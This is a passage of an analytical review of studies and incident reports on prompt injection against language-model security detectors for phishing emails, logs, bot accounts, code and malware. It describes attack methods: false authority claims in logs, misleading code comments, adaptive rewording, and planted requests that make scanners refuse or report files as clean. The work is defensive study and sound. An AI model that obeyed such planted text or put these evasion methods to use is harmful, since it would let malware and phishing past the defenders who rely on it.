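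A detector that flags nearly everything also resists attacks well. Grok-3 caught every rewritten email before the messages were added, but in another part of the study it wrongly flagged 24.1% of harmless English emails, compared with 10.0% for GPT-4o and 2.4% for Claude. Hasan and colleagues report perfect precision for all three models under attack. This is no evidence about false positives, because every attacked email was phishing and none could be wrongly flagged.

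### Rules that an attacker can satisfy

None of the injection experiments on pages, emails, logs or accounts includes a model released in 2026. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested eleven models released up to late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. He ran them under ten different system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The test emails were all synthetic, 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate, and the phishing emails contained no text aimed at the detector.

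One prompt told the models to trust an email mainly on whether the sender's address and the links in it belong to the same domain. It worked well on most of the phishing emails, raising average recall from 54.9% under a minimal prompt to 84.6%. It also kept false positives low. GPT-4o-mini wrongly blocked 3.8% of legitimate emails and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.1%, while the eleven models averaged 23% under the minimal prompt.

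In 73 of the phishing emails, however, the two domains matched. The models caught 43.1% of these under the domain rule and 81.2% under the minimal prompt. They could recognise the emails but followed the rule instead. Litvak examined 281 of the longer answers in which a model had let such an email through, and 98% of them cited the matching domains as a reason to trust it. In about a tenth, the model had noticed something odd and then dismissed it because the domains matched.

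This is the clearest case so far of a change that removes false positives and, in doing so, gives attackers a way to avoid detection. A simple program that applied the domain rule strictly would have the same weakness. It would have caught none of the 73 emails, so models that caught 43% of them still did better than the rule alone.

Litvak then revised the prompt to let the models block an email with matching domains if something else about it looked wrong. The table gives the results for five models.

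| Model | Caught with the rule (of 73) | Caught with the exception | False positives with the rule | False positives with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 42 | 0.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22 | 56 | 3.8% | 8.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 14 | 62 | 1.1% | 15.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 72 | 4.6% | 51.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46 | 70 | 2.6% | 67.6% |

GPT-5.2 also reached 72 of the 73, with a false-positive rate of 36.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 66 with a rate of 20.9%. Koide and colleagues concluded that defences are practical mainly for stronger models, because the side effects were worst for the smallest model in their test. Litvak's results don't fit that pattern. The exception worked well with GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, but led GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to flag a large share of ordinary mail. A team has to measure the side effects for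 its own combination of model and prompt.

The low false-positive rates under the domain rule also depend on the test set, in which 98.4% of the legitimate emails had matching domains. Real office mail often links to other domains, for instance to a shared document or a video call. When Litvak tested 100 legitimate emails of that kind, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89.

He also argues that no prompt can fully solve the problem, because a model can't tell from an email alone whether an unfamiliar domain is genuine. That is plausible, but his last experiment adds little support, because the models were bound to miss most of the emails he chose. He took ten phishing emails that had already got past three models under the revised prompt, then ran the same models on them again with the same prompt. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed nine of the ten, and Grok 4.1 Fast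 missed seven.

### Log entries

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested how an intruder's text in log entries affects GPT-4o-mini when it assists an analyst. In each condition, the model read 200 synthetic log entries, 120 malicious and 80 harmless. Every malicious entry contained a hostile message, and none of the harmless ones did.

The messages came in four types. Neither crude commands to ignore earlier instructions nor commands disguised as encoded text got any malicious entry labelled harmless. Messages falsely claiming to be from someone on the security team worked on 82 of 120 malicious entries (68%). Text imitating the structure of the log or an analyst's conclusion worked on 17%.

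Pandey and Bhujang then added structured prompting, which marks where each part of a log entry begins and ends and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. This cut the success rate of false authority claims from 68% to 15%. When they also added a filter that blanks out suspicious phrases, the rate was 22%, but the rise from 15% could be due to chance. When they instead combined structured prompting with a fixed set of answers, the rate was 33%, and with 120 entries per condition that rise is too large to attribute to chance. They suggest that a binary choice pushed the model towards "harmless", but the fixed set they describe has three labels, including "suspicious", so it is unclear why restricting the answers made the attack more successful.

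They also asked the model to summarise entries and to recommend a response. A message counted as successful in the summary task if the model's summary accepted the message's claim, left out the attack or ended with an unjustified all-clear. In the recommendation task, it counted as successful if the model advised that nothing needed to be done. The table shows how often the most effective of the four message types succeeded at each task.

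| Defence | Label | Summary | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Structured prompting | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Structured prompting and phrase filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Structured prompting and fixed answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Pandey and Bhujang emphasise the average success rate over all message types and tasks, which falls steadily from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. That average includes two message types that rarely or never work. If the attacker uses whichever message works best, fixed answers are the weakest of the three defences for labelling, though they help with summaries and recommendations.

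Failures in the summaries are especially worrying because they are hard to spot. Without defences, 96% of the summaries counted as failures under the most effective message, although none of them called an entry harmless outright. A monitoring program that searched for the word "harmless" would have missed them.

Pandey and Bhujang included the 80 harmless entries to expose any defence that simply labels everything malicious, but they don't report how many the model flagged. The study therefore can't show whether the defences increased false positives. In the benchmark of 135 alerts, GPT-4o-mini kept 34 of 80 false alerts without any attack. A tendency to flag too much might therefore partly explain both its complete resistance to crude commands and the drop from 68% to 15%.

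The results also date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulator from earlier publications on prompt injection, and it predicted that crude commands would succeed 92% of the time in labelling. With the real model, they never succeeded. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a newer model may resist false claims of authority better or be vulnerable to something else.

### Bot accounts

In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) tested whether three small models could distinguish Twitter accounts run by people from those run by automated programs (bots), using 1,000 accounts of each kind. The models read each account's profile and all its collected tweets. Without an attack, Llama 3 8B caught 99.3% of the bots and wrongly flagged 17.7% of the people, while Gemma 7B caught 86.5% and wrongly flagged 8.0%. Mistral 7B labelled almost every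 account human and caught only 4.5% of the bots, so its apparent resistance to attack is weak evidence of robustness.

The attacks either rewrote a bot's tweets to sound more human or added text aimed at the model. Orenstein and Birman's poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy reports that the attacks reduced accuracy by up to 48%. That figure understates the damage because half the accounts were people, so a detector with Gemma's false-positive rate of 8% would be 46% accurate even if it missed every bot. Under the three kinds of added text, Gemma's accuracy was between 46% and 47%, so if its false-positive rate stayed the same, it caught at most about 2% of the bots. By the same calculation, Llama caught between 2% and 31%.

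Rewriting did less harm, especially to Llama, whose average accuracy stayed above 80% for each rewriting method. It also has a drawback for the attacker. A bot meant to spread a slogan does so less effectively if its tweets no longer read like the originals, whereas adding text leaves the original wording in place. And because rewriting could fool an older classifier that judges the wording of tweets, the harm it did is weaker evidence of a problem specific to language models.

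Simple warnings to the model sometimes reduced accuracy. When Orenstein and Birman told Llama that an account's text might have been tampered with and gave it examples, its average accuracy under added text fell from 49% to 25%. Missed bots alone can't account for accuracy that low, so Llama must also have given a wrong or unusable answer for at least half of the people. Gemma's accuracy fell from 47% to 24%.

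Their best defence combines several models and prompts. One group votes on whether an account's text has been manipulated, and suspicious accounts go to the detector with extra protective instructions. The table gives averages for Llama and Gemma before and after the attacks, then the combined system's results.

| Condition | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.9% | 12.9% |
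| Under attack, no defence | 56.1% | 11.1% |
| Under attack, combined system | 85.5% | 13.0% |

The poster gives recall before the attack as 80.3%, but only the full paper's 92.9% fits the accuracy and false-positive rate that both report. On these figures, the combined system recovered most of the lost recall while wrongly flagging about 20 more people per 1,000 than the undefended detectors did under attack. That is a much better trade-off than InjectDefuser produced for Gemma 3. But Orenstein and Birman chose the components that had done best against these same attacks, so the system would probably do worse against new ones.

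The paper calls a false-positive rate of 13% low. If one account in 20 were a bot, about three quarters of the accounts the combined system flagged would still belong to people.

The detectors' recall also fell without any attack. When Orenstein and Birman repeated the original test about six months later, Llama's recall had fallen from 99.3% to 84.0% and Gemma's from 86.5% to 64.9%, perhaps because of updates to the models. An operator who saw recall fall by 20 points would have to rule out such a change before blaming an attacker.

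## Experiments with misleading text in source code

Programmers write comments to explain their code to other people. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but a language model reviewing the code reads them too. A contributor can therefore use them to make false claims about a program's safety without changing what the program does. In experiments, the effect of such claims has ranged from nothing measurable to overturning nearly every correct verdict.

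### Short programs with fixed comments

For *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability. Versions of the same program differed only in their comments. Some had no comments, some had accurate or neutral comments, and others had comments that misdescribed the code or falsely stated that it was safe. Eight models reviewed the programs, five of them under three system prompts, for 9,366 evaluations in all.

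The main comparison is much smaller, with 773 pairs. Each pair consists of a model's answers on the same program without comments and with comments that give false assurances. In most pairs, the model found the flaw both times or missed it both times. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs in which the answer changed. For DeepSeek Chat, six answers changed, one from found to missed and five from missed to found. If the comments had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time, so this is not good evidence of an effect.

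| Model | Recall without comments | Flaws lost with false assurances | Flaws gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 12 | 17 |

The change in the miss rate ranged from a fall of 5 percentage points for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to a rise of 4 for Sonar Pro, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But the tests on single models are too small to rule out effects that matter. Even a 5-point rise in misses, which Thornton considers important, could fall just short of significance (p = 0.06 if a model missed five more flaws out of 100 and caught no new ones). The combined results are more convincing, because across all eight models, adding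 false assurances led to 48 flaws being newly missed and 53 being newly caught. This makes an average rise in misses of more than about 2 points unlikely, though the uncertainty is somewhat larger than that figure implies because all the models reviewed the same programs.

Comments that misdescribed the code may have had a small effect. All five commercial models found fewer flaws with them than without any comments, by one to four points, but Thornton reports no paired test. Thornton tried three more elaborate kinds of false assurance on only 30 of the programs, which were easier than the other 70. Even without comments, the models found 98.0% of the flaws in those 30 and 90.5% in the rest. This difference helps explain why the assurances at first seemed to raise detection by 2 to 11 points.

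Software counted a flaw as found if the answer contained at least one word from a list for that type of flaw, so a model that only repeated a keyword from a comment could get credit for a flaw it had missed. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because the same list applies to both versions of a program. But only the version with comments has any to repeat, so this error can hide misses only there. In a check of 14 answers to programs with the more elaborate assurances, one was a false hit of this kind. If the same share, about 7%, applied to the main comparison, it would hide a rise in misses larger than the 5 points that Thornton considers important.

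The programs were also easy to judge because they were typically 15 to 60 lines long and ordinary static analysers could detect every flaw. Thornton wrote the comments once and explicitly excluded attackers who revise their text after seeing a model's response, so an adaptive attacker might achieve more than this result shows.

### What vulnerable samples alone cannot show

Thornton acknowledges that the study could not measure a false-positive rate because every program in it was vulnerable.

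*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 vulnerable files from real projects and 250 files in which developers had fixed the flaw. The researchers first made a neutral request for a review, then repeated it, adding that the file was free of a named type of flaw.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged: neutral | Vulnerable files flagged: reassured | Fixed files flagged: neutral | Fixed files flagged: reassured |
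|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

Under the neutral request, GPT-4o-mini had higher recall than any model in Thornton's test, but it flagged fixed files almost as often as vulnerable ones. Some of those flags were justified. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked 240 alarms on fixed files by hand and found that about a quarter concerned other real bugs. Even so, the detector was nearly useless, and a test on vulnerable files alone would have missed this because it would have measured only recall.

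The reassurance reduced false positives for all six models, and by more than it reduced recall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's flag rate fell by 41 points on the fixed files and 22 points on the vulnerable ones. Naming one type of flaw may have led the models to stop reporting unrelated problems. A team that tracked only false positives would have seen an improvement even with GPT-4o-mini, which had almost stopped flagging anything. In this test, the researchers put the reassurance in the request, where an outside contributor normally can't write.

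In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable functions and 435 harmless counterparts, and varied only the information around the code, such as the author's reputation, the wording of the task or the result of an earlier check. This information shifted the models' threshold for flagging code without making them better detectors. For each point by which recall moved, the false-positive rate moved by 0.994 points in the same direction (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Precision stayed between 0.49 and 0.55, about what random flagging would achieve, since half the functions were vulnerable.

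The models' explanations support this reading. In one condition, GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable functions that it had passed under the neutral request. It identified the real flaw in only two of them and was partly right about two more. A study with only vulnerable samples would record all nine as improvements.

### Adding a static analyser's findings

Thornton also tested defences on four of the commercial models. The most successful one gave the model a static analyser's findings and asked it to verify them. Detection rose from an average of about 92.5% to 96.9%.

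The two averages probably come from different mixes of programs. The defence results all correspond to whole numbers out of 290, which would fit a test that combined several kinds of comment and counted the 30 easier programs more than once. On that mix, the three models with complete results would have found about 94% of the flaws unaided, so the findings added about 3 points. Every finding correctly pointed to a vulnerability, so a model that just agreed with them would have gained as much as one that checked them.

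*Trusting the Tool* distinguishes between these possibilities using 187 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from real projects. True notes from an analyser raised the accuracy of two DeepSeek configurations by 2 points, and the confidence intervals include zero. The researchers also compared true notes with false ones about the same operations. False assurances that a safety check existed cut detection by DeepSeek's chat model from 75% to 64%. Ten vulnerable functions went from found to missed and one went from missed to found, a significant difference by McNemar's test. In later tests, four of seven other models lost 13 to 19 points.

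False alarms, by contrast, did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. When a note wrongly claimed that a fixed function lacked a check, DeepSeek's chat model judged the function safe more often than it did with true notes, apparently because it looked for the check and found it. Thornton's defence used only alarms, the kind of evidence that models in this study examined most critically. A system that also passes on an analyser's statements that code is safe carries a greater risk.

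### Malicious scripts of very different sizes

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a larger experiment, which the company ran after finding a real script with comments addressed to AI reviewers. Its researchers took 100 scripts that customers had run on its platform and that the company had confirmed were malicious or abusive. About half were for phishing and a third for disguising internet traffic. The researchers added between 1 and 1,000 misleading comments to each script and asked seven unnamed models whether the result was malicious. The experiment took 18,400 calls to the models.

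The models caught 67.3% of the unaltered scripts. Detection fell to 53.3% when misleading comments made up less than 1% of a file, but rose to 77.0% when they made up 1% to 10% and to about 99% when they made up more than half. Cloudflare concludes that a little misleading text can influence a model unnoticed, but that a large amount reveals the attacker.

Differences in file size could produce much the same pattern. Twenty comments may fill much of a tiny script but almost none of a huge one. The group with the smallest share of comments therefore contains a disproportionate number of huge files, in which detection was poor from the start.

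| Script size | Scripts | No added comments | 1 comment | 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

Without the 36 smallest scripts, the detection rate before anyone added comments would have been about 51%, lower than the 53.3% that Cloudflare attributes to the misleading text. Comments can make up most of a file only if the file is small, and the models caught 94% of the smallest scripts before comments were added. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) addresses a similar problem by following a test on real files with a second test in which file sizes and the positions of the flaws are evenly spread.

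A fairer comparison uses the same 100 scripts with different numbers of comments. The seven models averaged 68% with no added comments, 67% with 20 and 75% with 1,000, but some models changed much more than the average. Twenty comments lowered one of the cheaper models from 90% to 67% and raised another from 65% to 75%. With 1,000 comments, the second model reached 91%.

Most of the first model's losses were probably in scripts over 500 KB, since detection across all models stayed at 99% or higher for smaller scripts. The model could read at most 376 KB at a time, yet to reach 90% overall it must originally have flagged at least 23 of the 33 largest scripts. It may have recognised something suspicious in the part it read, or it may have tended to flag any large file. Cloudflare's test had no harmless scripts that could distinguish between these explanations.

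File size caused far more misses than the comments did. For scripts over 3 MB, the detection rate was between 12% and 18% regardless of what was in the comments. No model could read more than 2.8 MB, so none read any of these scripts in full, and some may never have received the malicious lines. A "harmless" verdict on such a file doesn't cover the part that the model didn't read. Cloudflare argues that a large amount of harmless code also distracts a model when the whole file fits. That is plausible, but the scripts over 3 MB aren't evidence for it, and only ten scripts were between 1 and 3 MB.

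The 99% figure also leaves out some failures. With 1,000 comments, some flagship models returned garbled text or refused to answer, and Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated detection rates by share of comments. A system that lets unanswered files through would catch a smaller share of scripts than the reported 99%.

### The language of the comments

Cloudflare repeated the test with comments in Estonian, Chinese, Russian and Arabic. With 1,000 comments per script, one of the cheaper models flagged 68% of the scripts with English comments and 82% with Russian comments. It treated the use of Russian as a sign of social engineering. One flagship model flagged 76% with English comments and 83% with each of the other four languages.

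Other differences were small. The average over all seven models ranged from 73% for Estonian to 78% for Russian. Cloudflare also reports that two flagship models were biased against Chinese and Arabic, but its figures for comments at this volume give little support for this. One model flagged 79% of scripts with either language and 75% with English, while the other flagged 69% with Chinese, 67% with Arabic and 68% with English. With only 100 scripts, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

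A detector that is more suspicious of Russian comments could raise more false alarms on harmless scripts that contain them, but on a collection of malicious scripts the same suspicion looks like better detection. Suppose a detector reviews 10,000 harmless scripts, 500 of them with Russian comments, and wrongly flags 15% of those 500 and 1% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate would be 1.7%, which might seem acceptable, but 75 of its 170 false alarms would fall on the 5% of scripts with Russian comments. Cloudflare's figures can't show whether this happens, because the comments it tested were repeated false claims rather than ordinary notes. A test would need harmless scripts with ordinary comments in each language.

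### Whether to remove comments

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a model reads the code, while Thornton advises against it. Thornton's advice rests mainly on DeepSeek Chat, whose detection rate fell from 93.0% with falsely reassuring comments to 89.0% with all comments removed. Sonar Pro lost one point, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 gained three and four. The three weakest models weren't part of this test, so there is little evidence that removing comments hurts weaker models. DeepSeek Chat had also scored 89.0% on the programs that never had comments, and the difference between that score and 93.0% was not statistically significant under McNemar's test.

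Cloudflare doesn't report results for removing comments as a defence, but its results on unaltered scripts give a rough estimate of the effect. Removing 20 misleading comments would have raised the most vulnerable model from 67% to 90%. It would also have lowered another model from 75% to 65%, because that model had treated the comments as a warning sign.

Neither study measured how removing comments affects false positives. A comment can explain why unusual code is safe, for instance because another part of the program has already checked the input. Without this explanation, a model may raise a false alarm, which would undo part of the benefit teams want from these detectors.

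### Why the results differ

File size explains most of the apparent conflict between Thornton's and Cloudflare's results. Thornton's programs were all short, and the misleading comments didn't noticeably reduce detection on Cloudflare's scripts under 500 KB either.

The type of flaw probably matters too. Shahriar and colleagues separated flaws with a recognisable pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice, from those that require following the program's state, such as a division by zero. Information about the author changed recall by an average of 17 points for state-dependent flaws and 9 for flaws with a recognisable pattern. An earlier verdict changed it by 17 and 10 points respectively. A familiar pattern is strong evidence of a flaw whatever the surrounding text claims, and most of the flaws in Thornton's programs were easy for the commercial models to recognise.

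Model strength is a weaker explanation. It clearly mattered in Alexopoulos and colleagues' test, where reassuring text lowered Claude Opus 4.5's recall by only 7 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 94. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed in Thornton's test, while different wordings of the request in Shahriar and colleagues' test changed their recall by up to 21 and 20 points, respectively. DeepSeek's chat model was also affected less by Thornton's comments than by the false assurances in *Trusting the Tool*, although the two tests may have used different versions of the model. The kind of text and the difficulty of the code must explain part of the gap between tests.

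A small average effect can also hide larger effects that cancel out. In Thornton's test, Llama missed 12 flaws with false assurances that it had caught without them, and caught 11 that it had missed. Thornton ran each test only once, so some of these changes may be random variation. If they are real, an attacker who needs one particular flaw to go undetected would benefit from the losses, even though Llama caught more flaws in other programs.

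The best-supported explanation for the largest differences is that some attackers revised their text. Alexopoulos and colleagues also tested two commercial review tools on 33 known vulnerabilities. The tools approved 4 without any misleading text, and stock phrases barely increased that number. Descriptions written for each change won approval for 15 at the first attempt, and revision then won approval for 17 of the other 18. These 17 approvals are especially informative because the tools and vulnerabilities were the same before and after revision, so differences in model strength, file size or type of flaw can't explain them. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) report in *ALIBI* that an adaptive attacker succeeded in more than 90% of cases against each of four detectors, including one in which several agents debate a suspected flaw before the verdict.

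Thornton's test didn't include revision, so its null result doesn't conflict with these successes. But revision isn't always necessary. The 15 approvals at the first attempt didn't involve any, and the false assurances in *Trusting the Tool* reduced detection without being revised.

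## Attempts seen against deployed detectors

Researchers know which items in a laboratory test carry hostile text and what verdict the detector gave on each. Companies that find such text in real malware or phishing emails can usually tell which verdict the attacker wanted, but they seldom know whether any detector gave it.

### Malware that asked for a clean verdict

In early June 2025, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malicious program to VirusTotal, a website that runs many antivirus products on each submitted file. The program contained an instruction telling any model that analysed it to report finding no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, ignored the instruction when given the code and continued their analysis.

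The program looked unfinished. It set up resources it never used and printed the data it collected on the screen instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research speculated that the motive was practical interest, curiosity or a personal statement. The sample shows that somebody had the idea, but it is weak evidence that active criminals were relying on it. The two failures are also weak evidence about deployed scanners, because Check Point Research used general-purpose models and one fixed text.

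*Two Years, 17K Downloads*, by the security company Koi, describes a package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, that posed as an add-on for a popular code-checking tool and copied passwords and access keys from developers' machines. One version also contained a sentence assuring the reader that the code was legitimate, which had no function in the program. This sentence triggered Koi's own detector, which the company had trained to look for attempts to manipulate AI tools.

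Koi's researchers write that they don't know whether the sentence ever fooled a security tool. The package had nearly 17,000 downloads, but the failure to act on a correct detection is a simpler explanation for how long it stayed available. An open-source project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. According to Koi, npm never removed the package, and the vulnerability databases listed only the old version, so the malware remained available for almost two more years.

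### Scripts and emails in spring 2026

In March 2026, Cloudflare analysts were investigating a surge of scripts that used the company's platform to disguise internet traffic. One script contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to AI reviewers, in several languages, that falsely described the code as safe. This discovery led to the company's experiment with 100 malicious scripts. Cloudflare doesn't report that the notices got the script past its detector. The notices were also hard to overlook, and the same routine analysis might have missed a single short sentence, so the discovery is weak evidence of how common less conspicuous attempts are.

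Two months later, Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email-security vendor Sublime Security, published *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, which described phishing emails that contained no instructions. One email posed as a warning about a cloud-storage account and contained a hidden copy of a real Adidas newsletter. Another posed as a health-insurance message and hid a long, uneventful story. The attackers presumably hoped that enough harmless text would outweigh the suspicious parts. Sublime's product flagged both emails, and its AI analyst identified the irrelevant story as an attempt to evade filters.

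Wescott told IT Brew, a technology news site, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine circumstances in which it would. He had first noticed the method about three months earlier and had seen "a few dozen" distinct cases in the week of the interview. His statement deserves some weight because he had examined the emails, and because a company that sells protection has a reason to make an attack sound dangerous. But such a company has just as much reason to say its product stopped the attack.

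A bigger limitation is that Sublime finds these emails mainly by catching them, so its count would miss any that fooled the detector and that no recipient reported. If 36 of these emails had been drawn at random from all those sent, and none had got through, the success rate would probably be below 8%, but Sublime's cases aren't a random sample. Sublime's product also considers signals such as the links and whether the sender has written before, so an email's failure against the whole product doesn't show that the language model in it would have resisted the text alone.

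It is also uncertain whether the senders had language models in mind. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports widespread use of hidden irrelevant text in malicious emails, and Lowd and Meek were already studying harmless words added to spam in 2005. Hidden filler can mislead older filters that weigh words, so it is evidence that the attacker expected an automatic filter, but not necessarily a language model. Bertiger and Wescott report that less than 1% of cases contain explicit instructions to a model, but don't say which cases they counted. Such attacks are probably still common in absolute numbers if the figure covers all malicious email, but they are very rare if it covers only emails with text aimed at a detector.

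Larger counts have the same problem. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the security company Barracuda identified more than a million phishing emails that contained hidden harmless text. According to the title, these emails evaded AI security, but a count of identified emails doesn't show how many reached an inbox.

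### Malicious packages in June 2026

On 8 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of several genuine packages for biology and machine learning on PyPI, the main public collection of Python code. Using one of these packages started a hidden program that stole passwords and access keys. StepSecurity (2026), a company that protects software-building systems, reports that the program's file also contained instructions for AI reviewers to ignore the code and describe the package as clean.

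Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes fake system instructions combined with material that models are trained to refuse to discuss. This combination could make a scanner refuse or lose track of its task, and the attackers may have wanted either result. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) points out that a refusal has the same effect as a false clean verdict wherever a system treats a missing verdict as a pass.

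Neither StepSecurity nor Socket shows that the text worked on any scanner. StepSecurity says only that a scanner could give a false clean verdict if it doesn't separate a package's content from its own instructions. Socket says that fixed patterns and other established static detection methods still recognise the malware. Socket's AI scanner correctly described one of the campaign's malicious packages, but that package didn't include the file with the hostile text, so the result doesn't show that the scanner can resist it.

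Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that the company quarantined six of the packages within 30 minutes of publication. One warning sign was that the attackers uploaded them with a tool Python developers don't normally use for this. A detector can check for this without reading the file, so the quick response isn't evidence that a model withstood the text either.

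The theft is not evidence of how well the scanners work, because the hidden program ran when a developer used the package, whether or not a model had reviewed it. A company whose passwords were stolen this way may not have had a language-model detector.

The packages do show that hostile text can go from appearing in none of a campaign's new releases to appearing in most of them within days. Socket counts 471 affected package versions across the wider campaign, 60 of them on PyPI. Zscaler found text aimed at AI scanners only in the June wave on PyPI, so at most about 13% of the 471 could have carried it. Within that wave, however, the attackers reused the same malicious program, including the text, in package after package.

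### Attempts to stop the analysis

Two other cases from 2026 involve groups that security companies link to governments, and in both the attacker tried to keep the model from completing its analysis. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes Mac malware that contains 38 fake system messages meant to make a model abandon or refuse its analysis. SentinelLABS attributes the malware with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea.

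According to Paganini (2026), in *macOS.Gaslight*, the sample appeared on VirusTotal on 22 May, and static antivirus engines still didn't detect it when SentinelLABS wrote its report. The fake messages probably weren't the reason, since they are meant to make a language model abandon its task and these engines don't use one. Socket's statement that established methods still worked on the June packages therefore doesn't hold for all malware of this kind.

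In September 2026, ESET, a Slovak antivirus company, reported a similar attempt in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used a short script to download and install further malware. The script included a request that models are trained to decline, which had no effect on what the script did. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker and believes the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. ESET doesn't report that any scanner did so.

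This is better evidence of what attackers expect than the unfinished program from 2025, because an active group used the text in a real operation. ESET infers that the group was allowing for an AI system in the target's defences, and notes that the group checked for well-known analysis tools in other recent attacks. But adding the text took almost no effort, so it would have made sense even if the group thought such a system unlikely. The text also doesn't establish that the target had such a system.

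Hostile text has caused refusals in laboratory tests, but the field reports don't show how many deployed scanners treat a refusal as a pass. Both groups may have guessed that some do.

### Invisible characters without instructions

A much larger campaign used a technique from prompt-injection research for a different purpose. Microsoft (2026) had written a rule to find emails containing a rare set of invisible characters, which researchers had used to hide instructions from people but not from models. The rule matched about 21,000 emails on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign used the characters heavily for about three months, peaking at 2.37 million emails in a day.

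In the emails Microsoft sampled, the senders had used the characters to break up words common in financial scams, so that software searching for those words wouldn't find them. Spammers have long done this with other invisible characters. Keyword filters were the obvious target, but Microsoft considers machine-learning classifiers the "bigger prize", because an unexpected character inside a word can also change how a classifier divides up the text. The campaign is evidence that attackers borrow from AI research, but the sampled emails held no hidden instructions, so it isn't evidence that the senders were trying to instruct a language model.

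Microsoft writes that other layers of its email protection, such as the reputation of senders and links, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. That figure comes from the company that sells the detectors and is a catch rate for many of them together. It doesn't measure how well the classifiers would have done alone or how much legitimate mail the same layers blocked. If 1% of the messages on the busiest day got past those layers, another detector would still have had to catch about 24,000 emails.

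ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that the senders abused, told Microsoft that its moderation system gives messages the same verdict with or without invisible characters. Even if that is true, the system may often have accepted both versions, since the campaign sent most of its mail through the service for months.

A detector's precision can change while the detector stays the same, as happened with Microsoft's rule. An early version matched harmless emails containing the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales, because the codes for those emoji include the characters it looked for. After Microsoft excluded them, most of the remaining matches came from security products and from researchers forwarding or testing messages that contained the characters. Once the campaign began, its finance-themed senders soon accounted for roughly 96% of matches. The rule's precision had risen to that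 level from close to zero because the base rate of malicious messages had risen.

### What the reports can and cannot show

An instruction addressed to a model in malware is good evidence that the author expected a model to read the file, because the instruction is useless against a reader that can't follow it. The June 2026 packages, the macOS malware and GuardBreaker all provide this evidence. The hidden newsletter and story don't, and the invisible characters certainly don't.

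These cases don't show how often attacks succeed, because successful attacks are harder to find than failed ones. A successful attack produces a "harmless" verdict that looks like all the correct ones in the system's records. To discover it, someone has to find the malware by another route, retrieve the old verdict and show that the attacker's text caused it, for instance by running the detector again with the text removed. When an attack fails, the detector or an analyst has already flagged the file.

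Suppose, for example, that attackers make 1,000 attempts and 100 of them fool a detector. If companies discover and publish 1% of the failures but only 0.1% of the successes, readers would see about nine reports of failed attempts and have a 90% chance of seeing no reports of successful ones. The cases published so far would look much the same whether attacks on deployed detectors worked one time in ten or never.

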